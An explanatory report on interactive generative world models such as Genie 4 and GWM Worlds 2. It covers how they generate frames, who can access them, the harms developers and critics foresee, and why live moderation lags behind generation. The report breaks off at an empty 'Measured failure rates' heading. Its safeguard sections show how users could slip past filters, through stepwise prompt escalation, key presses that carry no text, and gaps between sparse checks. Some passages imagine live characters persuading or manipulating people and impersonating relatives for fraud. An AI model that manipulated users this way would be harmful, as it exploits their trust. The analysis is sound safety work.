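# Interactive generative world models: the safety concerns and the argument that risk-taking deployment is rewarded

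## What interactive generative world models are and who can use them

An interactive generative world model is an AI system that produces an explorable scene live, one image at a time, in response to what a person does. The user types a description or supplies a picture, and moments later can use the keyboard to walk through a city street or fly down a canyon. In newer systems, the user can also type instructions that change the scene as it runs. A neural network predicts the next image, displays it, and uses the next key press to predict the one after that, with no scene built beforehand. It does this fast enough for the images to look like moving video. Two prominent examples in December 2026 are Genie 4, from the research laboratory Google DeepMind, and GWM Worlds 2, from the video-generation company Runway.

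Developers promote these models for games, film, teaching, design and robot training. They also concede that the technology brings new safety problems. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced an earlier model in *Genie 3*, they attributed these problems to its "open-ended and real-time capabilities". Access has widened considerably since then, which raises the question of whether competition rewards the developers who take the most risk. The answer depends largely on how the models work.

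### The prediction rule

Write x for a frame (a single image), a for the user's action, such as a key press or a turn of the camera, and c for any text instruction in force. The subscript t counts frames. The model then follows this rule:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p( xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ ; a₁, …, aₜ ; c₁, …, cₜ )

The model draws the next frame from a probability distribution p that depends on the frames, user actions and text so far. Training on recorded video shapes p so that plausible continuations are likely. The new frame then joins the history, and the model repeats the step. Engineers call this autoregressive or frame-by-frame generation. A chatbot produces text in much the same way, choosing each word based on the words before it. Jack Parker-Holder, who leads the Genie research, told heise online for *Like 2021 with LLMs* that Genie is "more of a language model than a classic video model".

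A world is hard to recreate because each step is a random draw. Google warns in *Get started with Project Genie*, the help page for its consumer app, that reusing the same prompts can produce a different world.

### One second of use

Suppose a user of Genie 4 is standing in an empty virtual street and presses W to walk forward. The model produces 24 frames a second, or one roughly every 42 milliseconds. The key press travels over the internet to a data centre, where it becomes the latest action a in the formula.

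The process of generating a frame is clearest for Genie 2, an older model that *Game Worlds on Tap* describes. An encoder compresses each earlier image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses those embeddings and the keyboard input to compute the embedding of the next frame. A decoder then turns that embedding into an image. Genie 4 may differ in the details, but it also has to produce each image from the earlier ones and the keyboard input, 24 times a second.

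The picture then travels back to the user. On a fast connection the whole loop takes about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, according to *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The user therefore sees five to twelve more frames of standing still before the street starts to move. The controls stutter noticeably if the network round trip alone takes more than 150 milliseconds. This is why Google serves the model only from data centres in the United States, and delays will be worst for users far from them. A mid-session prompt, which is a typed instruction to change the running world, takes one to two seconds (24 to 48 frames) to show its effect.

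### Memory and drift

If the user turns away from a building and then turns back, the model has to draw the building again, because no file stores it. The new version will match the old one only if the relevant earlier frames still influence the prediction. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that when a user returns to a spot after a minute, the model has to refer back to information from a minute earlier, and it has to do this several times a second while the history keeps growing. At 24 frames a second, a minute is 1,440 frames, which is about as far back as Genie 3's visual memory reached.

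Oasis, a live imitation of Minecraft that the companies Decart and Etched released in 2024, had far less memory. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that a player who looked up at the sky or down at the ground would find a new world on looking back. This would be expected if the model conditions on only a short run of recent frames, because frames that show only sky contain no information about the landscape. Genie 4 also works from a rolling window of frames, according to 凤凰网, though evidently a much longer one.

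Drift is the second problem. Each frame contains small errors, and the model predicts the next frame as if they were correct. If, for illustration, every frame came out 0.05 per cent darker than it should, nobody would notice the difference between two neighbouring frames. But after a minute, or 1,440 frames, the brightness would have fallen to about 49 per cent of where it began (0.9995 to the power of 1,440). Google does list "Streams get darker over time" among the known faults of its app, without giving a cause. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page warns that details and objects can shift as a session runs on, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around.

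### How it differs from its neighbours

A **video generator** produces a whole clip at once. In the notation above, it draws all the frames together from p(x₁, …, x_T | c), where x_T is the last frame and c is a prompt the user wrote beforehand. It can adjust the tenth frame to suit the two-hundredth, which helps keep the clip consistent. A live model can't do this because the two-hundredth frame depends on keys the user hasn't pressed yet. A person can also watch a finished clip before publishing it, but the later part of a live session doesn't exist until somebody plays it.

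A **game engine** stores every object, its position and its state, applies rules that programmers wrote, and renders the image from the result. If a door is locked, a variable records that. A generated world has only the sequence of images and what the network has learned from video. To take an example from Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a ball rolls when the player bumps into it because that is how balls usually behave in footage. Willison described Genie 2 as "effectively a game engine driven entirely by generative AI". That fits the experience of playing it but could mislead readers about how it works, because a developer has no door variable to inspect or set.

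A **stored 3D scene** captures a place in advance. Techniques such as Gaussian splatting recover shape and colour from dozens or hundreds of photographs and save them as a file, which anyone can examine from every side before visitors enter. Starling Lab (2026), a group at Stanford, compared such scenes with Genie 3 and noted that Genie 3 never generates the areas a user doesn't visit or look at. Its testers found a generated scene of the American Dust Bowl spatially coherent for about the first thirty seconds.

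Interactive generative world models are most easily confused with **internal world models**, which share the name. An internal world model is a compressed prediction of the environment that an agent uses for planning and that people never see. A robot, for example, might predict that a cup is about to tip over and represent the event as a few numbers, without a picture. Concerns about what a person might see or hear in a generated scene therefore don't apply to internal models. Ben Bariach drew the distinction in a January 2026 essay in the magazine *Noema*, but company definitions tend to blur it. Runway, in *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), defined a world model as AI that forms its own inner picture of a setting and uses it to simulate what would happen next, which describes a robot's internal prediction as well as it describes a playable desert. This ambiguity reflects the term's history, since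 the 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that popularised it among developers was about agents that learn with the help of internal predictions.

### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's first Genie, from 2024, learned from some 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. The footage did not record which buttons the players had pressed, so the model had to infer the possible actions from the images. It generated one frame a second. Genie 2 followed the same year and turned a single picture into a playable 3D world at 360p (360 lines of pixels). In theory a world could last up to 60 seconds, but Engadget reported in *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* that it often lost coherence much earlier. Users also had to enter their sequence of actions before generation began, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, so Genie 2 was not yet live in the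 sense used here. Genie 3, from 2025, was live, with 720p images at 24 frames a second and a few minutes of consistency. It was also the first in the series to accept prompts mid-session.

Genie 4, which Google DeepMind previewed in October 2026, keeps that resolution and frame rate and mainly adds sound and people. The model generates ambient noise, effects and spoken dialogue along with the images. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that characters can talk to one another or react to events as they happen. Users can type instructions to add people or objects, change the weather and move the camera.

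Genie 4 also relies on other Google models while it runs. According to *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026), Gemini Omni, a video generator, helps make the imagery realistic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model, keeps the frames consistent with one another. The reasoning model matters most for complicated requests, such as Google DeepMind's demonstration of a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. Gemini breaks a goal like this into steps, checks the incoming frames to see whether each step has succeeded, and revises the plan if the user intervenes. In a related robotics experiment, Google DeepMind feeds the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the scene is rendering, so some of the text in the formula's c comes from another AI model instead of the user.

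Published figures for the length of a Genie 4 session differ. Google DeepMind gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". Gangwar writes that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. 凤凰网, citing Google's documentation, gives a hard limit of 120 seconds, with the best coherence in the first 45 to 90. Two minutes is probably the ceiling, and one minute is about what a user can count on. Gangwar's comparison with Genie 3 is harder to explain, because Parker-Holder and Fruchter had reported several minutes of consistency for that model. By "limit", Gangwar may mean Genie 3's one-minute memory, or the 60-second cap that Google long imposed in its app.

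Runway took a different route to a similar product, according to *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026). It started with a model that generates whole clips of video and sound, then trained it further on structured prompts. One part of each prompt specifies what persists: the setting, the characters, a first image and the "laws" of the world, such as how gravity works. The other part is a timed stream of events, each with a start, an end and the character or scene it applies to. The resulting model was too slow for live use and was bidirectional, meaning that later frames could influence earlier ones, so Runway trained it again to run live, frame by frame. One person can now play a survivor crossing a desert while another, acting as director, changes the sunset to a starry night. Sessions have no preset length, though that is little evidence of how long a scene stays coherent.

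| System | Picture | Sound | Session length | Access, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | 720p, 24 frames a second | Yes | Up to 120 seconds | Paid subscription; paid programming interface |
| Genie 3, in Google's app | 720p, 24 frames a second | No | Up to 3 minutes | Paid subscription |
| GWM Worlds 2 | 720p, 24 frames a second | Yes | No preset limit | "Research Preview" |

### Who can use them

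The company or group that decides who may use a model, when, and with which safeguards is its deployer. It has four main options.

In a limited research preview, only a small, chosen group can use the model. Google first released Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators, and Genie 4 to what it calls trusted testers. But companies use such labels loosely. Google still called its Project Genie app an "early access research prototype" when any adult with the right subscription could use it, so Runway's label for GWM Worlds 2 doesn't by itself show how many people can try the model.

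With a paid subscription, any customer who meets the terms can use the model through the company's own app. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced this access in November for eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers, while customers on the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list.

A programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A game studio can then build generated worlds into its own product, and its players don't need to deal with Google. The model stays on Google's servers, so Google can still change the filters or close an account. Google opened Genie 4 to developers through an API, also in November, with no free tier. 凤凰网 puts the price at about $6.05 per minute of video and reports limits of two to ten simultaneous sessions and 50 to 1,000 requests a day, depending on the developer's payment tier. Generation and billing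 continue after the browser window closes, until the developer's program sends a command to end the session.

A developer gives up that control when it releases a model with open weights, which means publishing the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify a copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model or filter what it produces. Decart and Etched released a small version of Oasis this way in 2024. The Chinese company Skywork AI followed in August 2025 with Matrix-Game 2.0, which generates worlds lasting minutes at 25 frames a second, and Robbyant, a robotics company within China's Ant Group, released LingBot-World in January 2026. All three came out well before Genie 4, and newer open-weight models may have overtaken them.

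## The harms that developers and critics foresee for people

A generated world can harm the person who explores it, the people it depicts, and the companies whose games and characters it imitates. Developers have acknowledged some of these dangers, but the detail they give varies widely.

### What developers concede

In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter of Google DeepMind briefly acknowledged that a live, open-ended model creates new safety challenges, but they didn't say what those challenges were. They had consulted the company's Responsible Development & Innovation Team, and they described the small group of testers as a way to learn about the risks and how to reduce them.

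Five months later Google began selling access to the same model through its Project Genie app. The section "How we're building responsibly" in *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) lists three product weaknesses, none of which is a harm to people. Worlds may not look lifelike or follow the prompt, characters can be slow or hard to control, and sessions end after 60 seconds.

Google's concerns about harm seem clearer in what it tells Project Genie users than in the launch announcement. Google warns them that results can be "inaccurate or inappropriate" and that its protections reduce these risks without eliminating them. It admits only adults and forbids them from knowingly generating certain kinds of content. On the app's help page, Google mentions precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people. The caveats that Gangwar reports for Genie 4 are again about quality: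 the model is early and experimental, and long sessions can look inconsistent. But Google marks everything Genie 4 generates with SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI content.

Runway has been much more specific. In March 2026 it launched Runway Characters, which turns a single picture into a figure that can hold a live conversation. The product shows a character rather than a place to explore, but it is built on Runway's world model, GWM-1. *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly* (McDowell, 2026), a post on Runway's site, discusses impersonation, fraud, manipulation, emotional attachment and abusive behaviour. At launch Runway banned characters that depict children, and required authorisation for public figures and protected intellectual property. It also restricted medical, legal and financial advice and imitations of therapy. "We don't think we've solved these problems," McDowell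 wrote. The post lists possible harms but gives no figures on how often any of them has occurred.

The evidence for these harms varies widely. Some have already happened, and a developer has produced one in its own tests. The case for others rests on analogy with older products or on conjecture. The copying of games and characters is the best documented.

### Copied games and characters

The dispute over Google's use of protected characters began before Project Genie opened. In December 2025, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter over AI-generated images and videos. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* lists examples with characters from *Frozen*, *The Lion King*, *Deadpool* and *Star Wars*. Disney's letter named Google's image and video generators Veo, Imagen and Nano Banana, along with Gemini and YouTube. Disney also alleged that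 Google had refused to adopt protective measures that its competitors already used.

Disney did not object in principle to AI versions of its characters. Android Authority's *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images* (2025) points out that Disney announced a licensing deal with OpenAI the same day as its complaint to Google. Google removed the videos Disney had flagged, according to HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist*. It also defended its use of public web data for training and pointed to the controls it offers copyright holders.

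Project Genie opened seven weeks later, on January 29, 2026. Jay Peters, a reporter for The Verge with early access, made playable imitations of Nintendo's *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*. According to Kotaku, he also made a strange blend of two of Nintendo's *Metroid Prime* games. But he couldn't generate Disney characters. Bellan (2026) found in *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* that the app wouldn't even produce mermaids, and attributed this to Disney's letter.

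The Zelda imitation shows what a playable copy adds to a video clip. When Peters made the hero, Link, jump, he was surprised to see Link open a paraglider, as Link can in Nintendo's game. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) quotes his explanation that the model had probably learned from many videos of players jumping and then gliding. In terms of the prediction rule, the jump was the latest action a, and an open paraglider was a likely next frame. Like a video generator, a live model can copy how Link looks, but it can also copy how the game responds to its player, without a programmer writing that response. Google told Peters that it had trained the model mainly on publicly available web data, which makes his explanation plausible but doesn't establish which videos the model learned from.

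Shortly before Peters published his article, the app stopped making worlds based on *Super Mario 64* and began displaying a message about the "interests of third-party content providers". Diego Rivas, the product manager, told The Verge that Google was monitoring the experiment closely and listening to feedback.

Other users were making imitations too. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* describes clips in the style of Harry Potter and Grand Theft Auto. ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* mentions Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog, and concludes that the app apparently had no specific guardrails against copyrighted material. That is hard to reconcile with the blocks on Disney and Mario, unless Google was blocking properties one at a time. If so, Disney may have been protected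 on launch day because its lawyers had already complained.

Nintendo then had Genie-made clips taken down across social media, according to Destructoid. Takedowns can only remove posted recordings, so they don't affect private sessions, which leave nothing online for a rights holder to find. Destructoid also reports that shares in the game-engine maker Unity fell 24 per cent in a day, and those of Take-Two, which owns Grand Theft Auto, about eight per cent. Investors were presumably worried about competition from generated games in general, a separate concern from copied characters.

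This evidence shows that the copying actually happened. Several of the news reports describe the same test by Peters, so they add little confirmation. The clips from other users are better evidence that the fault he found wasn't rare.

### Sexual and violent scenes

The main evidence on sexual content comes from a developer's own test. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes a system that checks Runway's live video as the user watches it. Runway found that its filters caught requests for the worst content before generation began. But borderline requests sometimes got through and produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as adult female nipples, before the system cut the stream. The check takes a little under half a second on average, long enough for the user to see about a dozen frames.

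With an ordinary video generator, the company could have withheld the clip. A live user can also keep changing the scene after the opening request has passed inspection. Someone might begin with two people talking in a kitchen and then type a series of small changes that each look harmless. This is conjecture, since McDowell doesn't report a test of that kind. The post also doesn't include how many requests Runway tried or what share of them failed, and its one example is mild. The test shows that unwanted exposure can happen, but not how often it does or how much it hurts anyone.

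The evidence on violence is weaker. Runway gives "a sword slash" as an example of what a user of GWM Worlds 2 can type, and in one of its demonstrations the player jabs with a spear, so fighting is clearly an intended use. Conventional games have shown far bloodier scenes for decades. A generated world could add a choice of victim or event. A teenager could ask for a school that resembles their own, or restage a recent massacre from the attacker's viewpoint, which no mainstream publisher would sell. This is also conjecture, and a developer's filters might well block both requests.

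McDowell's March post raises the reverse problem, in which users harass a character or direct sexual material at it. McDowell writes that the character isn't necessarily harmed, but the habit may make such behaviour seem normal. Unlike a character in a recorded clip, a live character reacts to the abuse. McDowell offers no data on whether the behaviour carries over to real people and describes the research as ongoing.

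### Invented places that look real

A generated scene can mislead people even if it contains nothing offensive. Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes a tester who gave Project Genie a 1930s photograph of migrant workers by Dorothea Lange, then walked around inside the scene it generated. When the tester turned around, they saw a landscape that isn't in Lange's photograph, with matching period detail. Nothing in the image distinguished the photograph's content from what the model had made up, so the tester could tell only because they knew the original.

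A user can look in any direction in a generated world and find something plausible, whereas a photograph has visible edges. People would normally look around to check whether a place is real, so a scene that passes this check may be more convincing than a clip with a fixed camera. The same prompts can also produce a different world each time, so a fact-checker may have no original to compare a scene with.

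Most people who are deceived, though, would probably never enter the world themselves. Project Genie lets users download videos of their explorations, and Starling Lab worries that someone could post a recorded walk without context, as footage of a real place. The recording would be an ordinary fake video, and interactivity would have helped only the person who made it, by letting them choose the route and try again until the result looked right.

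Starling Lab also complained that the file carried no metadata about its origin. Developers have since made some progress on this. Besides Google's watermark on Genie 4, Runway has promised to label its live video using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Both help a journalist who has the right tool and thinks to use it, but a person walking through the scene still can't see which parts came from the photograph and which were generated.

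Real and invented details are harder to tell apart when a generated world starts from a real location. In May 2026 Google let Project Genie users start from a place in Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, beginning with locations in the United States. Rivas told heise online that users had kept typing requests such as "show me my hometown". The photograph sets the first view and the model predicts the rest, so someone who turns the corner from their old school might find a shop that never existed. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had listed imperfect geographic accuracy as a limitation of Genie 3, and the heise interview includes no measurement of how much Street View improves it. A false scene at a real address could damage a business or mislead someone planning a route, but these harms are conjectures.

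Interactive world models aim to produce images that look right. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief by Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), calls the resulting problem the "visual plausibility trap". A generated building, for instance, can look sound even if its structure is unstable. The brief focuses mainly on engineers or officials who rely on such a scene, but a casual visitor to a generated historical street could also assume it is accurate because it looks convincing.

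The claim that exploring a place makes it more believable is still only a reasonable guess. Starling Lab's trial involved one photograph and one tester, who already knew the scene was artificial. The tester thought a casual viewer could easily mistake it for a real place, but didn't show it to any casual viewers. Testing the claim would require letting some people explore a generated world, showing others a recorded clip of it, and asking both groups what they thought was real.

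### Real people's faces and homes

Runway Characters needs only one image of a person, and most people have a suitable photograph somewhere online. According to the abstract on Runway's *Research Papers* page, the system adds lip movements, gaze shifts and head motion. It computes each frame in 37 milliseconds, just within the 42 milliseconds available at 24 frames a second.

McDowell's main worry about impersonation is that a live character can answer back. A fraudster might send a woman a recorded video in which her grandson appears to ask for money. The recording can't respond if she asks which hospital he is in, but a live character can name one, start to cry and beg her to hurry. McDowell gives impersonated grandchildren, bank officials and police officers as examples.

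This fraud remains a forecast, and the post cites no case of it involving Runway's product. The product can already converse, and recorded deepfakes provide an analogy for the fraud. McDowell wrote in March that few people would really believe they were talking to a human, but expected that to change very quickly.

Safeguards are also likely to work better for celebrities than for everyone else. A company can compile a list of famous faces, but it can't easily tell whether a customer who uploads an ordinary woman's photograph has her permission. McDowell asks what verification Runway should require but doesn't answer the question. People can report a character that uses their likeness without consent, but first they have to find out that it exists. They may eventually come across a fake video of themselves on social media, but they probably won't see a private conversation between a fraudster's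 character and a victim.

A related problem is that people in a photograph may not have agreed to its being turned into an explorable world. Starling Lab's tester uploaded a picture of real migrant workers, and Project Genie accepted it, so Google's precautions for photos of people didn't block every such image at the time. The workers could not have agreed to have strangers walk among them, though it is debatable whether this wrongs anyone after some ninety years. A recent photograph of a funeral or a car crash would be more serious.

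Users may also reveal information about their own lives. Bariach, in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, suggests a photo of a living room as one starting point for a generated world. Google says in its notice that trained reviewers examine interactions with the app, and that it keeps these interactions for up to 18 months, separately from the user's account. It advises people not to enter anything confidential. Users who switch off their history keep future sessions out of human review. Being able to explore the generated world adds little to this risk, because an ordinary video generator that accepts pictures can collect the same photo.

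Zhang and colleagues foresee that a model fed by cameras and other sensors could infer household routines, health-related behaviour and social relationships that nobody had labelled. They are concerned with continuous sensing in homes, workplaces and cities, so their concern doesn't cover an app that receives one photograph. It would apply if companies built these models into glasses or other wearables, which Bariach considers increasingly plausible.

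### Children

Children could be harmed as users or as subjects. To protect child users, Google admits only adults to Project Genie, but that rule covers only Google's own app. If another company builds Genie 4 into a game, the players' ages depend on what Google requires of that company and how well the company checks. Nobody can enforce an age limit on an open-weight model running on a home computer.

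A child who gained access would face the same sexual or frightening images as an adult, but would be less able to recognise them as artificial. McDowell singles out younger users when discussing whether abusing a character might normalise harmful behaviour. The argument relies on an analogy with games and chatbots. Interactivity strengthens the analogy because the child takes part in what happens, but McDowell reports no incident or study.

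Sexual images of children are the gravest concern about children as subjects. McDowell says in the September post that Runway compares everything users upload or type with databases of known child sexual abuse material. These databases store hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images that investigators have identified. Runway also uses a classifier to look for uncatalogued material, which matters because a newly generated image won't match the fingerprint of an old one. Starting a live world from a real child's photograph would also let a user direct what the child appears to do, moment by moment. Runway's precautions show that it considers misuse likely enough to guard against, but they aren't evidence that misuse has occurred in a generated world.

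### Attachment and persuasion

McDowell fears that a character who is always available and attentive could replace human company, especially for people who are lonely or vulnerable. Some users will also confide grief, mental illness or thoughts of a crisis, and the character's reply could matter a great deal. A film can move its viewers, but it gives everyone the same lines, while a live character appears to respond to one person. Text chatbots do this too, but Runway adds a face and voice.

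Today's explorable worlds are poorly suited to forming such a bond. A Genie 4 session lasts two minutes at most, and a character generated from a short window of frames can't be expected to remember the user in the next session. An hour of video through the programming interface would cost developers about $363. GWM Worlds 2 has no preset session length, but a person or another program has to supply its characters' words, because Runway treats speech as another typed action. Runway Characters is closer to the companion McDowell has in mind, because the same face can return every day.

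These obstacles could disappear as sessions get longer and cheaper. For now, the concern about attachment is based on an analogy with chatbots, and the concern about absorption, in which people neglect their lives for an invented world, is based on an analogy with games. McDowell doesn't measure either. Starling Lab's tester called the scene's fidelity "uncomfortable", but also saw its textures soften and its shapes lose definition as the session went on. Such flaws currently give users frequent reminders that the world is generated.

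Persuasion is a subtler worry. People read sincerity in eye contact and empathy in facial expressions, and McDowell points out that a character can display these signals perfectly whether or not it deserves trust. An actor in an advertisement smiles at the same moment for every viewer, but a salesperson generated in real time could smile after a customer's objection and then try another argument.

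Bariach extends the idea to facial expressions. To a learning system, a furrowed brow is a physical pattern that tends to come before certain reactions, much as a tilting cup comes before a spill. A model trained on enough of these patterns might detect discomfort before a person mentions it and adjust its tone. That could make AI companions more responsive but also more persuasive. Bariach calls this a "more speculative frontier", and existing products are some distance from it. Genie 4, for example, receives key presses and typed text, which would not reveal a user's facial expression.

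Manipulation has begun to appear in the technical literature as a possible misuse. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (2026) includes a scenario in which someone uses a model of social behaviour for influence operations. Such a scenario can help defenders prepare, but it doesn't show how persuasive these systems are. Testing that would mean comparing how often people change their minds after a live character, a recorded video and a text chatbot present the same argument.

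### How much of this is new

Sceptics can accept most of these harms but deny that explorable worlds cause them. Zhang and colleagues write that much of what world models raise "is already familiar". Earlier AI models had already raised concerns about deception, malicious use and the unauthorised use of copyrighted work. Pete Lewin, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, also thought that Project Genie raised familiar legal questions, according to WN Hub. Disney's letter supports this view, since the company wrote it to complain about Google's AI images and videos before Project Genie existed. People had also used xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Sora to depict real people without their consent, with no explorable world involved.

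Bariach adds that too much caution also does moral harm. The printing press spread propaganda and cars brought new dangers, but both were worth having, and Bariach thinks the benefits of world models may also far outweigh their risks. Some of the people making these arguments have ties to the industry, which is a reason to check their claims. Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the Stanford brief, is chief executive of World Labs, which sells a world generator, and Bariach has worked at AI companies. The Disney example, however, is valid regardless of who cites it.

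The sceptics are most convincing about attachment and persuasion, because a chatbot can already talk to someone for hours. They are also right that recordings posted online deceive people in the same way as any other fake clip. Their argument is weaker for harms that happen during a session, because the usual protections against harmful games and videos depend on examining a finished work. A ratings board can look at a game before it goes on sale, and a platform can review a video before recommending it, but neither can inspect a live session in advance.

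## Why a live world is harder to safeguard than a finished clip

Mitchell reported in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (2026) that OpenAI checked each prompt to its video generator, Sora 2, along with the generated frames and a transcript of any speech, then scanned the clip again if the user shared it to Sora's feed. A slow check only made the user wait longer for a finished clip, but in a live world, the user may see prohibited content before a slow check can block it.

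### What each safeguard can see

Developers can start by removing unwanted footage from the training data. This changes p in the prediction rule, making some frames less likely whatever the user does. It takes no time during a session and works as well for a live world as for a clip. But models combine things they have learned separately, so a model trained on knives and arguments may be able to produce a stabbing without footage of one. A developer can hardly remove every knife and every argument. Developers can also miss unwanted footage, which the model may then reproduce. In *VMDT*, a set of tests for video models, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the generator VideoCrafter2 sometimes reproduced watermarks from copyrighted training footage.

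The company can also check the user's prompt and any uploaded picture. OpenAI asked Sora users who uploaded photos of friends or family to attest that those people had consented, and set tighter limits for images of children. A company can run the same checks at the start of a live world. Project Genie has a convenient point for them, because the app shows a still preview that the user can adjust before entering. Rivas and colleagues present the preview as a creative tool, so its use for safety is an inference.

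Once the session starts, the user supplies two more kinds of input: text prompts and key presses. A text filter can check the prompts, and it has time to do so because they take one to two seconds to show an effect. Key presses are harder to filter because they contain no text, and W means "forward" whether the path leads to a playground or a car crash. Runway also lets players of GWM Worlds 2 assign a recurring typed action to a key. A filter might reasonably approve a sword slash when the player faces a dragon, but the player can press the same key later when facing a child.

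An output check examines the frames, so it applies whether a prompt or a key press produced them. Live generation weakens this safeguard most, because checking takes time.

Watermarks and provenance records can help trace a recording afterwards, but they don't prevent a frame from appearing. SynthID makes small changes to images and sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can recognise. In a live world, the server has to add this mark to each frame before sending it, because nobody will process a finished file later. C2PA instead attaches a signed record to a file. Someone who films or records the screen makes a new file without that record, whereas an invisible watermark may survive if the copy is good enough. OpenAI also added a visible moving mark with the creator's name to many Sora videos. The absence of a mark doesn't show that footage is real.

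Account and age limits depend on who the user is, regardless of what is on the screen, though they let a company suspend someone who repeatedly breaks its rules. For Sora, OpenAI placed stronger restrictions on mature material for teenagers, while Google excludes them from Project Genie. Enforcement depends on evidence. Google tells users to report an offensive result by opening an existing project and flagging the clip, so they can report it only afterwards. 凤凰网 reports that nobody can re-enter a Genie 4 session once it ends. The prompts alone won't recreate it, so a reviewer needs a recording of what appeared.

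### The time budget

At 24 frames a second, generating a frame can take up nearly all of the 42 milliseconds available. Runway's character system leaves five milliseconds, but Runway's check on live video takes nearly half a second, about a hundred times as long.

More hardware can increase the number of frames checked, but it doesn't necessarily make each check faster. If a check takes half a second, twelve checkers taking frames in turn could examine all 24 frames a second. But each result would still arrive half a second after its frame, when the user had already seen a dozen more. McDowell concludes that safety systems for live media must be "predictive, not just reactive". A predictive system would judge the current scene and the user's next action together before the next frame exists, which is difficult when that frame is drawn at random.

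### False alarms

A checker that looks more often also has more chances to make a mistake. Let f be the probability that it wrongly flags a harmless frame, and assume for the moment that its errors are independent. If it makes n checks in a session, the share of harmless sessions it interrupts is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A two-minute session at 24 frames a second has 2,880 frames. If a checker examines every frame and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, with independent errors, it interrupts 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸⁰, or about 94 per cent, of harmless sessions. Checking once a second reduces the number of checks to 120 and the share of harmless sessions interrupted to about 11 per cent. A checker with the same error rate that gave one verdict on each finished clip would block one harmless clip in a thousand.

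Even interrupting 11 per cent of harmless sessions would be hard to tolerate. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful and the checker catches all of them. In 100,000 sessions it would make 100 correct interruptions and about 11,300 false ones, so fewer than one interruption in a hundred would be justified. To keep false interruptions down to 1 per cent of harmless sessions, a checker that examines every frame could wrongly flag only about one frame in 287,000. A checker that runs once a second could wrongly flag only about one check in 12,000.

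Real frames aren't independent, however, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A checker that mistakes a beach scene for nudity in one frame will probably do so in the next. Suppose the checker is either right or wrong about each two-second stretch as a whole. The session then contains 60 independent judgements instead of 2,880, and the checker interrupts about 6 per cent of harmless sessions. It still flags an average of 2.88 harmless frames per session, but they fall in fewer sessions. Most users would never notice the fault, but those who often generate beach scenes might encounter it constantly.

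Correlated errors also undermine the rule of cutting the stream only after two flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent, that rule would reduce false interruptions from 94 per cent of sessions to about 0.3 per cent. When errors are correlated, a checker that wrongly flags one frame will usually flag the next one too. Harms can go undetected for the same reason. If a checker misses a harmful frame one time in five, ten independent checks would almost certainly catch it, but ten checks of nearly the same picture could all fail.

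Checking once a second saves money and avoids some false alarms, but it leaves 23 of every 24 frames unexamined. A harmful image that appears for a quarter of a second has a three-in-four chance of falling between checks. If the image stays on the screen, the next check comes half a second later on average. At roughly Runway's speed, the check takes another half second to return a result, and by then the user has seen about 24 frames of the image.

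Sparse checks can also miss a harm that lasts for the whole session. Potter and colleagues list rapid flashing as a risk because it can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A light that flashes ten times a second would appear steady in samples taken exactly once a second, since each sample would catch the light at the same point in its cycle.

### Cases that are hard to check

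A user who begins in a crowded town square might ask for smoke, then for people to run, then for some of them to lie still, and end up with a massacre. A filter that reads each prompt separately will miss this. To catch it, a filter has to judge each new prompt against the current scene. It also has to check text from other AI models. These include Gemini and now, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), an agent that helps Project Genie's users build worlds through conversation.

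Other harms emerge only when someone views the frames in sequence. Potter and colleagues call these temporal risks. For example, a player might follow a woman through several streets for two minutes. Any single frame would show just two pedestrians, and a filter would receive only ordinary movement keys. A finished clip can contain the same sequence, but a checker can watch all of it before deciding whether to allow it.

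Spoken dialogue is easier to check when it starts as text. In GWM Worlds 2 the lines are typed, so a filter can check the words before the character speaks. If Genie 4 has no written script for its dialogue, a checker has to transcribe the sound and wait until there is enough of the sentence to understand. At 150 words a minute, an eight-word sentence takes 3.2 seconds, or about 77 frames, and the last word can change its meaning. A transcript also wouldn't show that a character sounds like a particular person.

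Project Genie has a public gallery where users can open curated worlds and build on the prompts behind them. Google may have reviewed a world before displaying it, but that review covers only what appeared in one run. The next visitor can explore places the reviewer never saw, and a remix can add people or objects that weren't in the original. On Sora's feed, everyone saw the same file, and people who let others use their likeness could see and delete every Sora video that included it, even another user's unpublished draft. A live session has no draft to delete, though a company could check permission again each time someone starts a remix.

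### Measured failure rates

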